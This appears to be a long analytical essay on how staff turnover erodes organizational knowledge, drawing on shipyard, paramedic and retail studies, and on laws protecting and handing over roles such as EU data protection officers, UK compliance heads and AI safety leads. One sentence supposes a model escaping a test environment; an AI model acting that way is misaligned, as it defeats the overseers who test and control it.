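Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated the model for American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Their results implied that a yard retained about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, so only about 3% would have remained after a year without building. A yard's total output to date was therefore a poor measure of its current knowledge.

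The famous finding of rapid forgetting at Liberty shipyards may be badly exaggerated. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. Without that adjustment, a yard that slows down because it has switched to an unfamiliar ship can appear to have forgotten how to build the old one.

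Evidence from aircraft plants also suggests that companies can retain knowledge through a major disruption. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes economists' research on the cost of building two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken over on the production line, so somebody in the plant was still practicing the work. This evidence may apply less to resignations, because people who resign, unlike strikers, usually don't come back.

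Shipyard studies couldn't separate the effect of workers leaving from that of workers getting out of practice, because they had no record of who did what. David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) used such a record for ambulance crews in Mississippi. The study analyzed responses to injuries between 2001 and 2005, and counted each paramedic's experience from 1991 onward. It measured performance as the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Because the nearest available ambulance normally responds, experienced paramedics did not systematically get the easier cases.

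The ambulance companies retained about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next. David and Brachet estimated separate retention rates for people who stayed and people who left. Suppose a paramedic has experience worth 100 runs. A quarter later, it is worth 77 runs to the company if she stays and 37 if she leaves. Of the 63 runs' worth lost when she leaves, 23 would have been lost anyway, so turnover accounts for the other 40, or nearly two-thirds. David and Brachet put the share at 62%, after also allowing for the recent experience that a newcomer contributes.

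The 62% figure describes what happens when an inexperienced person replaces an average paramedic. Departures account for a smaller share of all the forgetting in these companies, since most paramedics stay in most quarters. According to David and Brachet, the overall rate of 70% is a weighted average of the 77% and the 37%. This implies a weight of about 18% for the experience of people who had left, so turnover would explain only about a quarter of all forgetting. This rough calculation suggests that a company could stop every resignation and still lose a lot of experience because its remaining staff get out of practice.

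The effect on trip times was also fairly small. By David and Brachet's estimate, a paramedic with 50% more experience was roughly 40 seconds faster per trip. Losing 30% of her experience would add about half a minute to a 36-minute trip. Half a minute can matter to a bleeding patient, but an organization can lose much of its experience and get only slightly worse at a familiar task.

After accounting for differences between areas, David and Brachet found no clear link between a company's response times and its rates of hiring and departure. These rates don't reflect experience, so two companies of the same size can report the same turnover even if one replaces a paramedic who has attended 1,000 accidents and the other replaces one who has attended 20.

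### Turnover and results across many organizations

Most research leaves out knowledge and compares turnover directly with an organization's results. Two meta-analyses from 2013 cover much of it, one by Park and Shaw and the other by Hancock, Allen and colleagues. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, the second of these, drew on 48 studies, and the management scholar Boudreau adds the figure for profits in his account of it.

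| Review | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Turnover and profits | −.03 |
| Hancock and colleagues | Turnover among managers and performance | −.08 |
| Hancock and colleagues | Turnover and customer service | −.10 |
| Hancock and colleagues | Turnover and quality or safety | −.12 |
| Park and Shaw | All turnover and performance | −.15 |
| Park and Shaw | Resignations and performance | −.15 |
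| Park and Shaw | Layoffs and performance | −.17 |
| Park and Shaw | Dismissals and performance | −.01 |

The correlation of −.12 for quality and safety is no stronger than the one between role ambiguity and performance rated by others. The link with profits is weaker, which makes sense because profits depend on many things besides the staff. Hancock and colleagues found that turnover is linked to financial results through outcomes closer to the work, such as service and quality.

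Park and Shaw's correlation of −.17 between layoffs and performance is important for safety teams because a layoff may cut an entire function, including its best people. Dismissals are hardly linked to performance, presumably because employers dismiss people they can do without. The layoff correlation probably overstates the harm, though, because companies also lay people off when they are already doing badly.

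Later, larger reviews have not changed the overall picture much. *Causes and Consequences of Collective Turnover* (Heavey, Holwerda and Hausknecht, 2013) combined 694 results from 82 studies and mostly found the expected relationships. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) describes a 2017 meta-analysis of 156 studies by Hancock and colleagues. Higher turnover still went with worse performance overall, but 35 of the studies found a curve, usually one where a little turnover went with better performance and a lot went with worse.

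To better tell cause from effect, *How Costly is Turnover?* (Kuhn and Yu, 2019) follows small retail sales teams day by day and uses a rule that employees must give notice before quitting. Sales productivity fell between an employee's notice and her departure, after she left, and again after a new person started. The loss therefore begins while the departing employee is still there, when a manager would want her to be writing handover notes.

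In *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov ran a randomized trial in a large retail chain. The chief executive asked some store managers to do what they could to reduce resignations. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and fell again after a reminder. Sales didn't change. The managers had spent more time on their staff and less on customers, which may have offset the benefit of keeping people. A head of safety who spends half the week persuading people to stay also has less time to read test results.

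### Why turnover hurt some stores less

*Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) examines whether a company can make turnover less harmful without reducing it. The study uses 48 months of data from the US stores of a major retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service.

The effect of turnover differed greatly between stores. Ton and Huckman compared them by "process conformance", the extent to which managers try to reduce variation by holding staff to prescribed standards for each task. Rising turnover had a pronounced negative effect on performance at low-conformance stores, where managers tolerated deviations from company policies and procedures, but no negative effect at high-conformance stores, where managers enforced them.

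For example, both kinds of store might have to return unsold goods to a warehouse every week. In the strict store, a new employee follows a one-page list, and anyone on the shift can answer her questions because they all do it the same way. In the relaxed store, a clerk with eight years' experience has worked out his own system. It may well be faster than the company's, but when he leaves, nobody else can use it, and the official list no longer matches how the store arranges its goods.

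Ton and Huckman didn't assign managers to be strict or relaxed, so the managers who enforced procedures may also have been better at training people, which would protect a store in the same way. The stores were at least easy to compare, since they all belonged to one company and did much the same work.

A later study suggests that procedures offer only partial protection against the effects of turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) followed 30 divisions of one government agency. For tasks with high process conformance, performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then declined once turnover became high. Teams still need some experienced people who know how to follow the procedures, and at very high turnover there may be too few.

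Ton and Huckman limit their advice to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. Some safety work fits that description. A team can write down which tests to run on every model, how to score them and who has to see the results, then check that people follow the list. The list is much less help when a model does something no one has seen before. *Please Don't Go* (Carvalho, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) recommends that software companies have people work in pairs and alternate roles, as well as document their projects. Pairing and alternating roles spread knowledge that nobody has written down, but they take up two people's time where one person might have been enough.

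### When losing people helps

Employees who leave tend to be weaker performers than those who stay. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987) combined 24 studies of 7,717 people and found a correlation of −.28 between performance and leaving. The results varied considerably between studies, so a company can't assume that it can spare most of the people who leave.

Zubanov and Shakina explain why this benefit shrinks as turnover rises. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers. Half suit the job and handle 12 cases a day, and half don't and handle 8, for an average of 10. Twenty people leave, of whom 14 are poor matches. If half of their replacements suit the job, the company has 54 good matches and 46 poor ones, and the average rises to 10.16. If 60 leave instead, the poor matches start to run out, so perhaps 36 of the leavers are poor matches and 24 are good ones. The average then rises to only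 10.24, although the company has had to recruit and train three times as many people. If all 100 leave, the average is back at 10.

Zubanov and Shakina applied a model of this kind to two retail firms. In the first, turnover had some benefits, and its net cost was about zero. The second selected and trained its employees more carefully and relied more on their knowledge. There, turnover had no benefits and cost about 1% of net sales. In both firms, sales fell after a manager left. A safety team is probably more like the second firm, since its members need a lot of specialized knowledge and companies usually choose them carefully.

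The benefit also depends on whether employers can tell who performs badly. A sales manager can look up how much each person sold. On a safety team, the head of product may see someone who often objects to launches as a poor performer and someone who approves everything as efficient. If the company's measure of success is vague, it could be glad to lose some of its most careful testers.

New people can also improve a group that has become too uniform. March (1991) built a simulation in which the members of an organization hold beliefs about the outside world, some true and some false. Members gradually adopt the organization's official beliefs, which in turn shift toward the views of the members who are right most often. If members adopt the official beliefs quickly, everyone soon agrees, and the organization stops learning while some of those beliefs are still wrong. When March replaced members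 with newcomers at a moderate rate, the official beliefs became more accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they disagreed with the other members.

Carley (1992) simulated organizations that faced a stream of similar problems, each too complex for any one person to see in full. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less, especially when the problem couldn't easily be divided into parts. Many safety teams rely on discussion among specialists, so they may be more like Carley's teams and lose more from turnover than a hierarchy would.

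These simulations can show that an argument is consistent, but not how much turnover is good for a real team. March's simulated newcomers need no training, and no one has to remember what a previous member promised. Still, the safety team could benefit in the way he describes. The engineer's successor might ask why the alarm threshold is 30, learn that nobody knows, and check the scoring software himself. He then finds that the number has been out of date for months. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* makes the related point that companies sometimes benefit from forgetting on purpose. A company could get some of the benefit of turnover without losing anyone, for example by asking someone from another team to question one old test every month.

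### Losses that stay hidden until something fails

An AI safety team can lose important knowledge without seeing any change in its results, because the most serious failures it tries to prevent may never have happened before. By contrast, when X cut its safety staff, the slower responses to users' reports were measurable within months because thousands of reports arrived every day.

Suppose lost knowledge doubles the chance that a launch leads to a serious failure, from 1% to 2%. For a company that launches 12 products a year, the chance of getting through a year without a failure falls from 89% to 78%. The weakened team would still have a 48% chance of going three years without one. OpenAI's three heads of preparedness held the post for less than three years in total, so the person in charge when the knowledge was lost might well be gone before anything went wrong.

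The usual measures of performance can improve while safety gets worse. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) examined Calship, one of the largest wartime shipyards, where output per worker had risen impressively. Part of the increase came from more equipment and part from lower quality, which Thompson measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Judged only by its output, the yard would have seemed to be learning fast. A safety team that approves models more quickly after its most skeptical members leave could give the same impression.

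It is hard to say whether turnover harms safety teams more than it harms the organizations in these studies. Broken relationships should matter more on a safety team, because a judgment about a model may need several specialists who know one another's strengths, while a paramedic does much of her work with one partner. People also get little practice with rare events. David and Brachet found that each additional day since a paramedic's last accident call added about a second to the next response, and that experience with other emergencies, such as strokes, didn't clearly help. Someone who handles routine abuse reports all year may be similarly out of practice when a model escapes from a test environment.

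AI changes quickly, and David and Brachet point out that departures do less harm when new technology reduces the value of old experience. Much of what an engineer knew about testing a 2024 chatbot would be little help in testing a 2026 agent that can operate a computer by itself. Knowledge of the company lasts longer. A successor will still need to know why managers rejected a safeguard, which executive promised to reconsider it and what happened the last time someone ignored a warning.

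A company can check what its team has forgotten before a failure occurs. Every six months, someone outside the team could alter a model so that it gives dangerous advice in one unusual situation, then record whether the testers find the fault and how long they take. If they found 16 of 20 planted faults before a reorganization and 9 of 20 after it, the company would have good reason to worry, although the second set of faults might have been harder to find. Testers who become very good at finding planted faults could also still miss a problem that nobody had thought to plant.

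## Officers whose independence and handover are set by law

No law required the invented AI company to ask its departing engineer why she had set the alarm at 30, but some older fields do have laws on handover. A company that sells medicines in the EU must describe its safety-monitoring system in a file and arrange cover for the person who runs it. A British bank must try to give a new head of compliance everything she needs to know before she starts. Other laws deal more with pressure on officers than with handover, and may forbid an employer to dismiss an officer for doing her job.

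| Officer | Who appoints | What the officer decides | Who can remove the officer | Required records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer (EU) | The organization | How to carry out her own tasks; she advises on the use of personal data | The organization, but not for doing the job | Her contact details, published and sent to the regulator |
| Head of compliance at a very large platform (EU) | The company, whose management body must make sure she is an independent senior manager | How to monitor compliance; she can warn the management body | The company, with the management body's prior approval | Her name and contact details, sent to regulators |
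| Qualified person for pharmacovigilance (EU) | The company licensed to sell the medicine | How the safety-monitoring system works | The company, which must always have someone in the post | A master file that includes her duties and backup |
| Senior manager, such as a head of compliance (UK) | The firm, once the regulator approves | Whatever the firm assigns to her | The firm; the regulator can also withdraw approval | A statement of responsibilities and, at larger firms, records of the handover |
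| Clinical safety officer (England) | Senior management at the software's maker and at the organization using it | Whether the safety documents are adequate | The employer | A hazard log and a safety case |

None of these laws gives its officer a general power to stop a product.

### The data protection officer

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organizations use personal data. It requires nearly all public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. Other organizations must appoint one if their core activities involve regularly monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and several organizations may share one.

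Suppose Nadia is the data protection officer at a hospital that wants to use patient records to predict who will miss an appointment. Article 38 requires the hospital to involve her in good time and to give her resources and access to the data. Under Article 39, she advises the hospital, monitors whether it follows the law and deals with the regulator. If asked, she also advises on the impact assessment, in which the hospital studies the dangers to patients before a risky use of their data. She can conclude that the plan is illegal, but the hospital decides whether to go ahead.

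The GDPR protects her freedom to reach that conclusion. Nobody at the hospital may instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, or dismiss or penalize her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and the hospital must make sure that her other duties don't conflict with this role.

If the hypothetical head of AI safety had the same protection, the head of research could not give her a lower rating in December for writing an alarming report, but she still could not delay Tuesday's release. Of the five parts of a mandate, the GDPR is strongest on the reporting line and weakest on decision rights. It also sets no measure of success, although its ban on penalties limits how an employer can use a bad measure against the officer.

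These articles still apply in the form the EU adopted in 2016. A wider revision of EU digital law, the Digital Omnibus, has been under discussion since November 2025. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists simpler impact assessments among the revision's aims, which would affect some of the work Nadia advises on. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the other EU institutions would follow. The changes were still proposals in late November, when a European commissioner discussed them at a conference that Duball covered in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

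### Two dismissals that reached the EU's highest court

In two German cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made clear that the ban on dismissal covers only one reason for dismissing someone.

In the first case, a German company, Leistritz, gave its head of legal affairs the additional role of data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice as part of a restructuring, because it planned to outsource its internal legal advice and data protection work. German law goes further than the GDPR and lets an employer end such an officer's contract only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify termination without notice. The lower German courts found that the restructuring was not such a reason, so the notice was invalid.

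In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU ruled that Germany could protect data protection officers from dismissal more strictly than the GDPR does, as long as the extra protection didn't undermine the GDPR's aims. The court explained that the GDPR itself protects officers from dismissal only when the grounds relate to their tasks, and isn't meant to govern the whole employment relationship.

In a country with no stricter rule, a company could therefore probably remove its officer through a genuine restructuring. It might also dismiss her over her last report and call it a restructuring, and she would have to show the real reason. This is a large gap in protection for safety teams, which lose many people and relationships to reorganizations.

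The second case concerned FC, as the court calls him, who had worked for the chipmaker X-FAB since 1993 and chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In 2015, X-FAB and its sister companies also made him their data protection officer. The regional data protection authority objected to him holding both roles, and the companies removed him as officer in December 2017. They removed him again on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, in case the first removal was invalid. He sued to keep the post and won in the first two German courts.

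The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) confirmed that a data protection officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the officer would then be reviewing their own decisions. National courts must judge this case by case, considering the organization's structure and policies. The court added that national law may not prevent an employer from removing an officer whose conflict of interests prevents independent work. Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled against FC, finding that chairing a works council is normally incompatible with the post.

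The same test is useful outside data protection. A head of AI safety would fail it if she also chose which abilities to train into a model. She would probably pass if she also ran the company's office security, though she might not have time for both jobs.

### What the regulators' survey found

In 2023, 25 national regulators investigated the position of data protection officers and how far organizations follow these rules. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the regulators work together, published the results in January 2024 as *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. The report draws on 17,490 replies to a questionnaire sent to about 62,000 organizations and officers.

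| Question | Median result |
|---|---|
| Does the officer work full time in the role? | 46% |
| Does she always get enough information to do the job? | 42% |
| Does the organization follow her opinions "very well"? | 54% |
| Does it always record its reasons for not following her advice? | 35% |
| Does she receive instructions on how to do her tasks? | 14% |
| Does she take part in decisions on processing personal data? | 17% |
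| Does she draft and carry out impact assessments? | 33% |
| Does she report to top management only once or twice a year? | 46% |

*Medians of the national results, from the EDPB report.*

Some of these answers describe practices that the law prohibits. About one in seven officers receives instructions on her tasks, which she shouldn't. A third carry out impact assessments, which the organization is supposed to do and the officer is supposed to check. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said their officer belonged to the highest level of management, where she probably helps decide how the organization uses data.

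On average, about 17% of respondents said that the officer wasn't expected to report to top management, and in four countries the share was at least 30%. One authority found officers in junior positions whose only link to top management was a dotted line on the organization chart.

When regulators questioned private organizations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66% when they questioned public bodies. Officers in the private sector were also more likely to have a deputy (56%, compared with 36% in the public sector). The GDPR doesn't require a deputy, but some authorities were concerned that organizations lacked one, and the EDPB considers this a problem when the officer falls ill or resigns. Twelve respondents admitted that they had no officer although the law required one. One explanation was that the officer had quit and the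 organization couldn't find a replacement.

The survey probably makes the role look better than it is, because organizations sent 86% of the replies, so most answers were self-assessments. On average, 61% of organizations said they followed their officer's opinions very well, but only 47% of officers agreed. Only two authorities contacted both groups, so differences between countries could explain part of the gap. The EDPB's press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), calls the results encouraging and attributes them to what officers declared, although organizations answered most of the questionnaires.

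The averages also give every country equal weight. One authority processed 10 replies and another 10,257, so a reply in the first country affects the European average about a thousand times as much as one in the second.

Between zero and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that an officer had been dismissed or penalized for doing the job. The ban on such punishment may be working, but an employer that punished its officer has good reason not to tell a regulator. Officers may also avoid punishment by never writing anything that would provoke it. One authority pointed out that officers may hesitate to criticize an organization that controls their budget, and only about 47% of officers with a budget managed it themselves.

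### The head of compliance at a very large platform

The EU's Digital Services Act gives compliance officers a different kind of protection. Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these companies must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, headed by an independent senior manager with no other area to run. This manager reports directly to the management body, which in most companies is the board, and the company can't remove them without that body's prior approval.

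The GDPR bars employers from dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, but an employer can get around this by giving a false reason. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires the board to approve the removal of a head of compliance. This stops a chief executive from quietly dismissing her, but does not protect her if the whole board wants her gone. A law could easily combine the two protections by requiring the board to approve the dismissal and to record a reason unrelated to the officer's findings.

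The head of compliance's powers are less clear than her position. Suppose a platform's software recommends extreme dieting videos to teenagers, and she believes the company has to change it, but the head of product refuses. Under Article 41, her tasks include "ensuring" that the company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against such risks. But the article gives her authority and resources to *monitor* compliance, and if the head of product refuses, she can warn the board. She is responsible for an outcome that other people decide, like the compliance officers who fear liability for misconduct they couldn't see.

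Article 41 at least makes it hard for the board to remain ignorant of these risks. The board has to approve the company's strategy for managing them at least once a year, take an active part in decisions about them and make sure there are adequate resources. If the head of compliance warns the board about the dieting videos in March and the board approves an unchanged strategy in June, regulators can ask why it changed nothing.

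Article 41 protects the head of compliance more fully than the people whose work she depends on. Platforms can lay off moderators or safety engineers without showing that the board approved each cut. But a cut as deep as Twitter's, from 279 safety engineers to 55, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to fund risk management adequately. Companies must also give regulators the name of each head of compliance, so regulators could work out how long these people stay in the post, though the article doesn't require anyone to publish the names.

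### A deputy and a file for medicines

Pharmacovigilance means watching for harmful effects of a medicine once patients are using it. Trials involve too few people to reveal every rare effect, so a company must keep collecting reports for as long as it sells the product. EU Directive 2001/83 requires the company to have a qualified person responsible for this work "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. That person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give regulators the person's name and contact details.

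The company appoints her and can replace her. EU law doesn't protect her from dismissal as it does Nadia, but it requires the post to be filled. Implementing Regulation 520/2012 also requires the company to give her enough authority to influence the performance of the monitoring system, which she is responsible for setting up and maintaining. The company or the regulator decides whether to withdraw a medicine, although her judgment may strongly influence the decision.

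The company must also maintain a master file that describes the system. It sets out the officer's duties and qualifications, the backup arrangements for her absence, the sources of safety reports, the computer systems that store them and the tasks contractors perform. Regulators can demand a copy.

Suppose a company sells an arthritis drug, and two hospitals report liver failure in patients on a Saturday when the qualified person is on vacation. Calls to her number go to her deputy, who can look up which contractor received the reports and how to search for similar cases. The deputy might well be slower than she would be, but doesn't need to find out who is in charge.

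When an audit of the system finds a serious problem, the company must put a note about it in the master file, and may remove the note only after fixing the problem completely. This requirement is especially useful to a successor because, if the qualified person resigns halfway through a repair, the unfinished work is recorded in the same file as the description of the system. An AI company could do the same with its safety tests. A note reading "the scoring software mistakes chemistry homework for dangerous answers" would have stayed in the file until someone fixed the software, and would have reminded that person to lower the alarm threshold.

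A backup also makes it less likely that a company loses all its knowledge at once. If the qualified person and her deputy each have a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, and decide independently, the chance that both leave is 4%. But close colleagues don't always decide independently, and a reorganization can move both of them on the same day. The deputy also has to practice, because someone who has been named in the file for five years without ever handling a case isn't ready to take over.

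### A change of compliance head at a British bank

The UK's rules for senior managers in finance, introduced for banks in 2016 after the financial crisis, deal most directly with what one officeholder tells the next. Suppose Martin, head of compliance at a British bank, resigns in March and leaves at the end of June. The bank wants to replace him with Aisha, who works for a competitor.

Aisha can't take over until she is approved by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. The bank must first make sure she is suitable, which includes getting references from her employers over the past six years. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she will be accountable for.

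While writing Aisha's statement, the bank finds that it leaves out customer complaints. Martin had also supervised those, because he had once run that department and nobody had wanted to take it from him. The bank must also maintain a map of how responsibilities are divided among its senior managers, and each part of its business must have a senior manager in charge, so it has to add complaints to somebody's statement. At the company in the chatbot case, nobody had to check for such gaps, and four teams could each leave the work to the others.

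The bank must then take all reasonable steps to give Aisha, before she starts, the information and materials she could reasonably expect to need. These explicitly include unresolved or possible breaches of the rules and unresolved concerns raised by regulators. The bank needs a written policy on handovers and a record of what it did in this one. The FCA's guidance encourages a note from her predecessor that includes judgment and opinion as well as facts and makes clear which problems matter most.

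Martin's note might include this:

> The software that flags suspicious payments missed about 400 in February. The supplier has promised a fix by August, but it missed its last two deadlines, so I would not rely on this one. We rejected a cheaper fix because it hides repeat payments. The finance director agreed on May 12 to pay for two more reviewers if the supplier is late again (email attached). The FCA has asked about this twice.

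In August the supplier misses the deadline, and Aisha asks the finance director for the two reviewers. He can still refuse, but he can't say he never heard of the agreement. When the manager who had promised to fix Ruth's transcription software changed jobs, she had no such record of the promise.

The rule applies even when the predecessor doesn't cooperate. If the bank had dismissed Martin in April and escorted him out of the building, it would still have had to gather the information Aisha needed from his files and colleagues. The rules let somebody stand in without approval for up to 12 weeks when a senior manager's absence is temporary or unforeseen. Firms complained that approval could take longer than that, and in July 2025 the regulators proposed letting the stand-in continue as long as the firm applied for approval within the 12 weeks.

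Martin may not write such a candid note. If the missed payments later lead to an investigation, the note will show what he knew and when, so he has a reason to make it vague or to bury the problem among 60 pages of minor ones. The bank's lawyers may encourage him to do so. But a note showing that he identified the fault, chased the supplier and got a promise of more staff is good evidence that he did his job.

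Martin can't put everything he knows in a note. Aisha still has to learn which trader's explanations to distrust and how to raise a problem with the chief executive. A few weeks of working together would help, but the handover rules don't require any overlap. They also apply only to banks, insurers and the larger or more complex of the other firms, so a small investment adviser could replace its head of compliance without following them.

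### The clinician responsible for hospital software

According to Yoo and colleagues, NHS England's standards similarly require both the manufacturer of a health IT system (under DCB0129) and the organization that deploys it, such as a hospital (under DCB0160), to designate a clinical safety officer. The officer is a senior clinician with current professional registration who is accountable for the system's safety documentation.

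The main documents are a hazard log and a safety case. The hazard log lists the ways the software could harm a patient, how likely and serious each would be, and what the manufacturer or hospital has done about it. The safety case gives the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place.

For example, a prescribing system might show a patient's allergies on a second screen that busy doctors don't open. The hazard log would record that a doctor could prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient, and that the manufacturer had added a warning doctors must dismiss before continuing. Three years later, doctors might complain about too many warnings, and a new designer might propose removing this one. Even if everyone who worked on the original version had left, she could read in the log why the warning was added. She could still remove it if she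 found another way to prevent the error, such as putting allergies on the first screen.

Having an officer at both organizations makes sense because neither knows enough by itself. The manufacturer knows how the software works, and the hospital knows that its night staff share one computer among six people. But each officer may assume that the other has dealt with a hazard. The hospital's officer needs to read the manufacturer's log and check which safeguards depend on action by the hospital.

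Professional registration gives the clinical safety officer a duty to a regulator outside the company. If her employer asks her to approve a misleading safety case, she can reply that the regulator could take away her right to practice. AI safety engineers have no license to lose, so they can't make this argument. However, the standards don't give her the protection from dismissal that the GDPR gives data protection officers, and a manager who dislikes her answer may look for another clinician who will approve the safety case.

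### Whether these roles improve results or lengthen tenure

There is little good evidence on either question. Nearly all organizations covered by one of these laws must have the officer, so there are few similar organizations without one to compare them with. The laws also brought other changes. If a hospital's records became more secure after 2018, the cause might be the data protection officer or the threat of large fines.

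The survey of data protection officers is weak evidence of whether such rules work, because it measured whether organizations say they follow their officer's advice, not whether anyone's data was safer as a result. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated its rules for senior managers in 2020. A large majority of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' behavior. This is also weak evidence, since firms may hesitate to tell their supervisor that its rules don't work.

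The survey's figures on length of service are even harder to use. The EDPB found that, when asked how long officers were appointed for, some respondents gave the time they expected to spend in the role and others the time already served. About 47% of officers had at least six years' experience in the role, although the GDPR had applied for only five, so some must have been counting similar jobs under older national laws. Years of experience also don't measure tenure in one organization, since an officer could gain six years' experience across four employers.

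Comparing Germany with other EU countries could show whether strict protection from dismissal keeps data protection officers in their jobs longer. In Leistritz, the CJEU mentions that some German legal writers thought this protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time once they have appointed her. If they are right, officers should stay longer in Germany than in countries that have only the GDPR's basic protection. Researchers would also need to compare officers with other specialists in the same countries, such as company lawyers, because people in some countries change jobs less often regardless of how the law protects officers.

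In November 2019, Germany also raised the threshold at which a company must have an officer, from ten people regularly handling personal data by computer to 20. Researchers could compare companies with 10 to 19 such employees, many of which no longer needed an officer, with slightly larger ones that still did. If serious complaints or data leaks rose only among the smaller companies that dropped the officer, that would be fairly strong evidence that the role had done some good. The comparison would miss slow effects, since a company can benefit from an officer's work for a while after she leaves.

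For now, the case for these roles rests mostly on reasoning about how they work. That reasoning is more convincing for handover than for independence. A successor who receives a list of open problems knows more than one who doesn't, though how much this improves results is unclear. Protection from dismissal helps only if officers would otherwise have stayed silent and managers act on what they say.

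### Paperwork and a person to blame

A skeptic could still argue that these laws mainly produce documents. A company can appoint an officer, give her half a day a week, file her reports and continue as before, leaving the legally required role decoupled from how the company operates. When something goes wrong, the company can point to the officer whose name is on the form.

The survey partly supports the skeptic's view. Only about a third of respondents said the organization always recorded its reasons for rejecting the officer's advice. An organization that gives no reasons can consult its officer every week without her advice affecting any decision. When officers carry out impact assessments themselves, the organization loses the independent check on those assessments.

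More paperwork can reduce safety if it uses up the time of the few people who understand the risks. A clinical safety officer who spends three days formatting a 200-page safety case has three fewer days to watch doctors use the software. A serious hazard can also be easier to miss in a long document.

Records can still be useful. Martin's note about the missed payments is half a page long, and Aisha can act on it. A company can test a record by asking someone who didn't write it to use it for a task, such as finding every unresolved hazard that could kill a patient. If that takes more than an hour, the company should probably shorten the record before adding anything to it.

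The complaint about blame applies more to some of these laws than to others. Under the GDPR, legal responsibility stays with the organization. Regulators can fine it for breaking the rules on data protection officers, up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Nadia's hospital can't escape a fine by saying she should have objected more strongly, and if she did object in writing, its position is worse.

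The UK's rules expose individuals to penalties, but a written statement of each manager's responsibilities also limits what that manager can be blamed for. To penalize Aisha for a breach by the bank, the regulator has to show that it happened in an area she was responsible for and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. If the breach concerned complaints, she could point out that complaints were in another manager's statement. The rules cover the chief executive and the heads of the main business areas as well as the compliance chief.

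The skeptic's argument is strongest where an officer is responsible for a result but lacks the power to produce it. The platform's head of compliance is in this position because she must "ensure" measures that she can only recommend. A law could fix this by giving her power over the measures, or by making her responsible only for finding problems and reporting them accurately. Requiring managers to answer her in writing would help in either case, because there would be a record of who decided not to act.

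### What AI rules require so far

AI rules have copied some of these features, mainly those on governance and protection for people who speak up, but very little about handover.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models should assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees the risks, executives in the business manage them, a separate executive monitors how well they do it, and internal or external auditors check the whole process. The monitoring executive cannot also run activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. This restriction is close to the test in the X-FAB case. An executive who runs both research and safety, as OpenAI's does, could manage the risks under this arrangement,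 but someone else would have to do the monitoring.

The code also requires adequate staff, money, computing power and access to information for these roles. Developers must describe the division of responsibilities in the safety framework they give the EU's AI Office, so the regulator can see who is supposed to do what. Companies may choose not to sign the code, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives the monitoring executive no protection like Article 41's requirement that the board approve a dismissal, and it doesn't require a deputy or a handover note.

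California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, their "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. The law doesn't require a safety officer, so a developer could meet this requirement by describing either a powerful head of safety or a committee that only gives advice. But developers must follow the framework they publish, so a company that promises its head of safety a right to delay releases can face a penalty for ignoring it.

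SB 53 protects individual employees more than the positions they hold. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

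This would help the invented head of safety if the Thursday test suggested that the model could help with a chemical weapon capable of killing large numbers of people. It wouldn't help Ruth, since garbled transcripts of job interviews fall far short of a catastrophic risk. The protection is also clearer for someone who reports a danger than for someone whose careful, routine work slows launches. Data protection officers have broader protection because the GDPR covers all their tasks, including routine ones.

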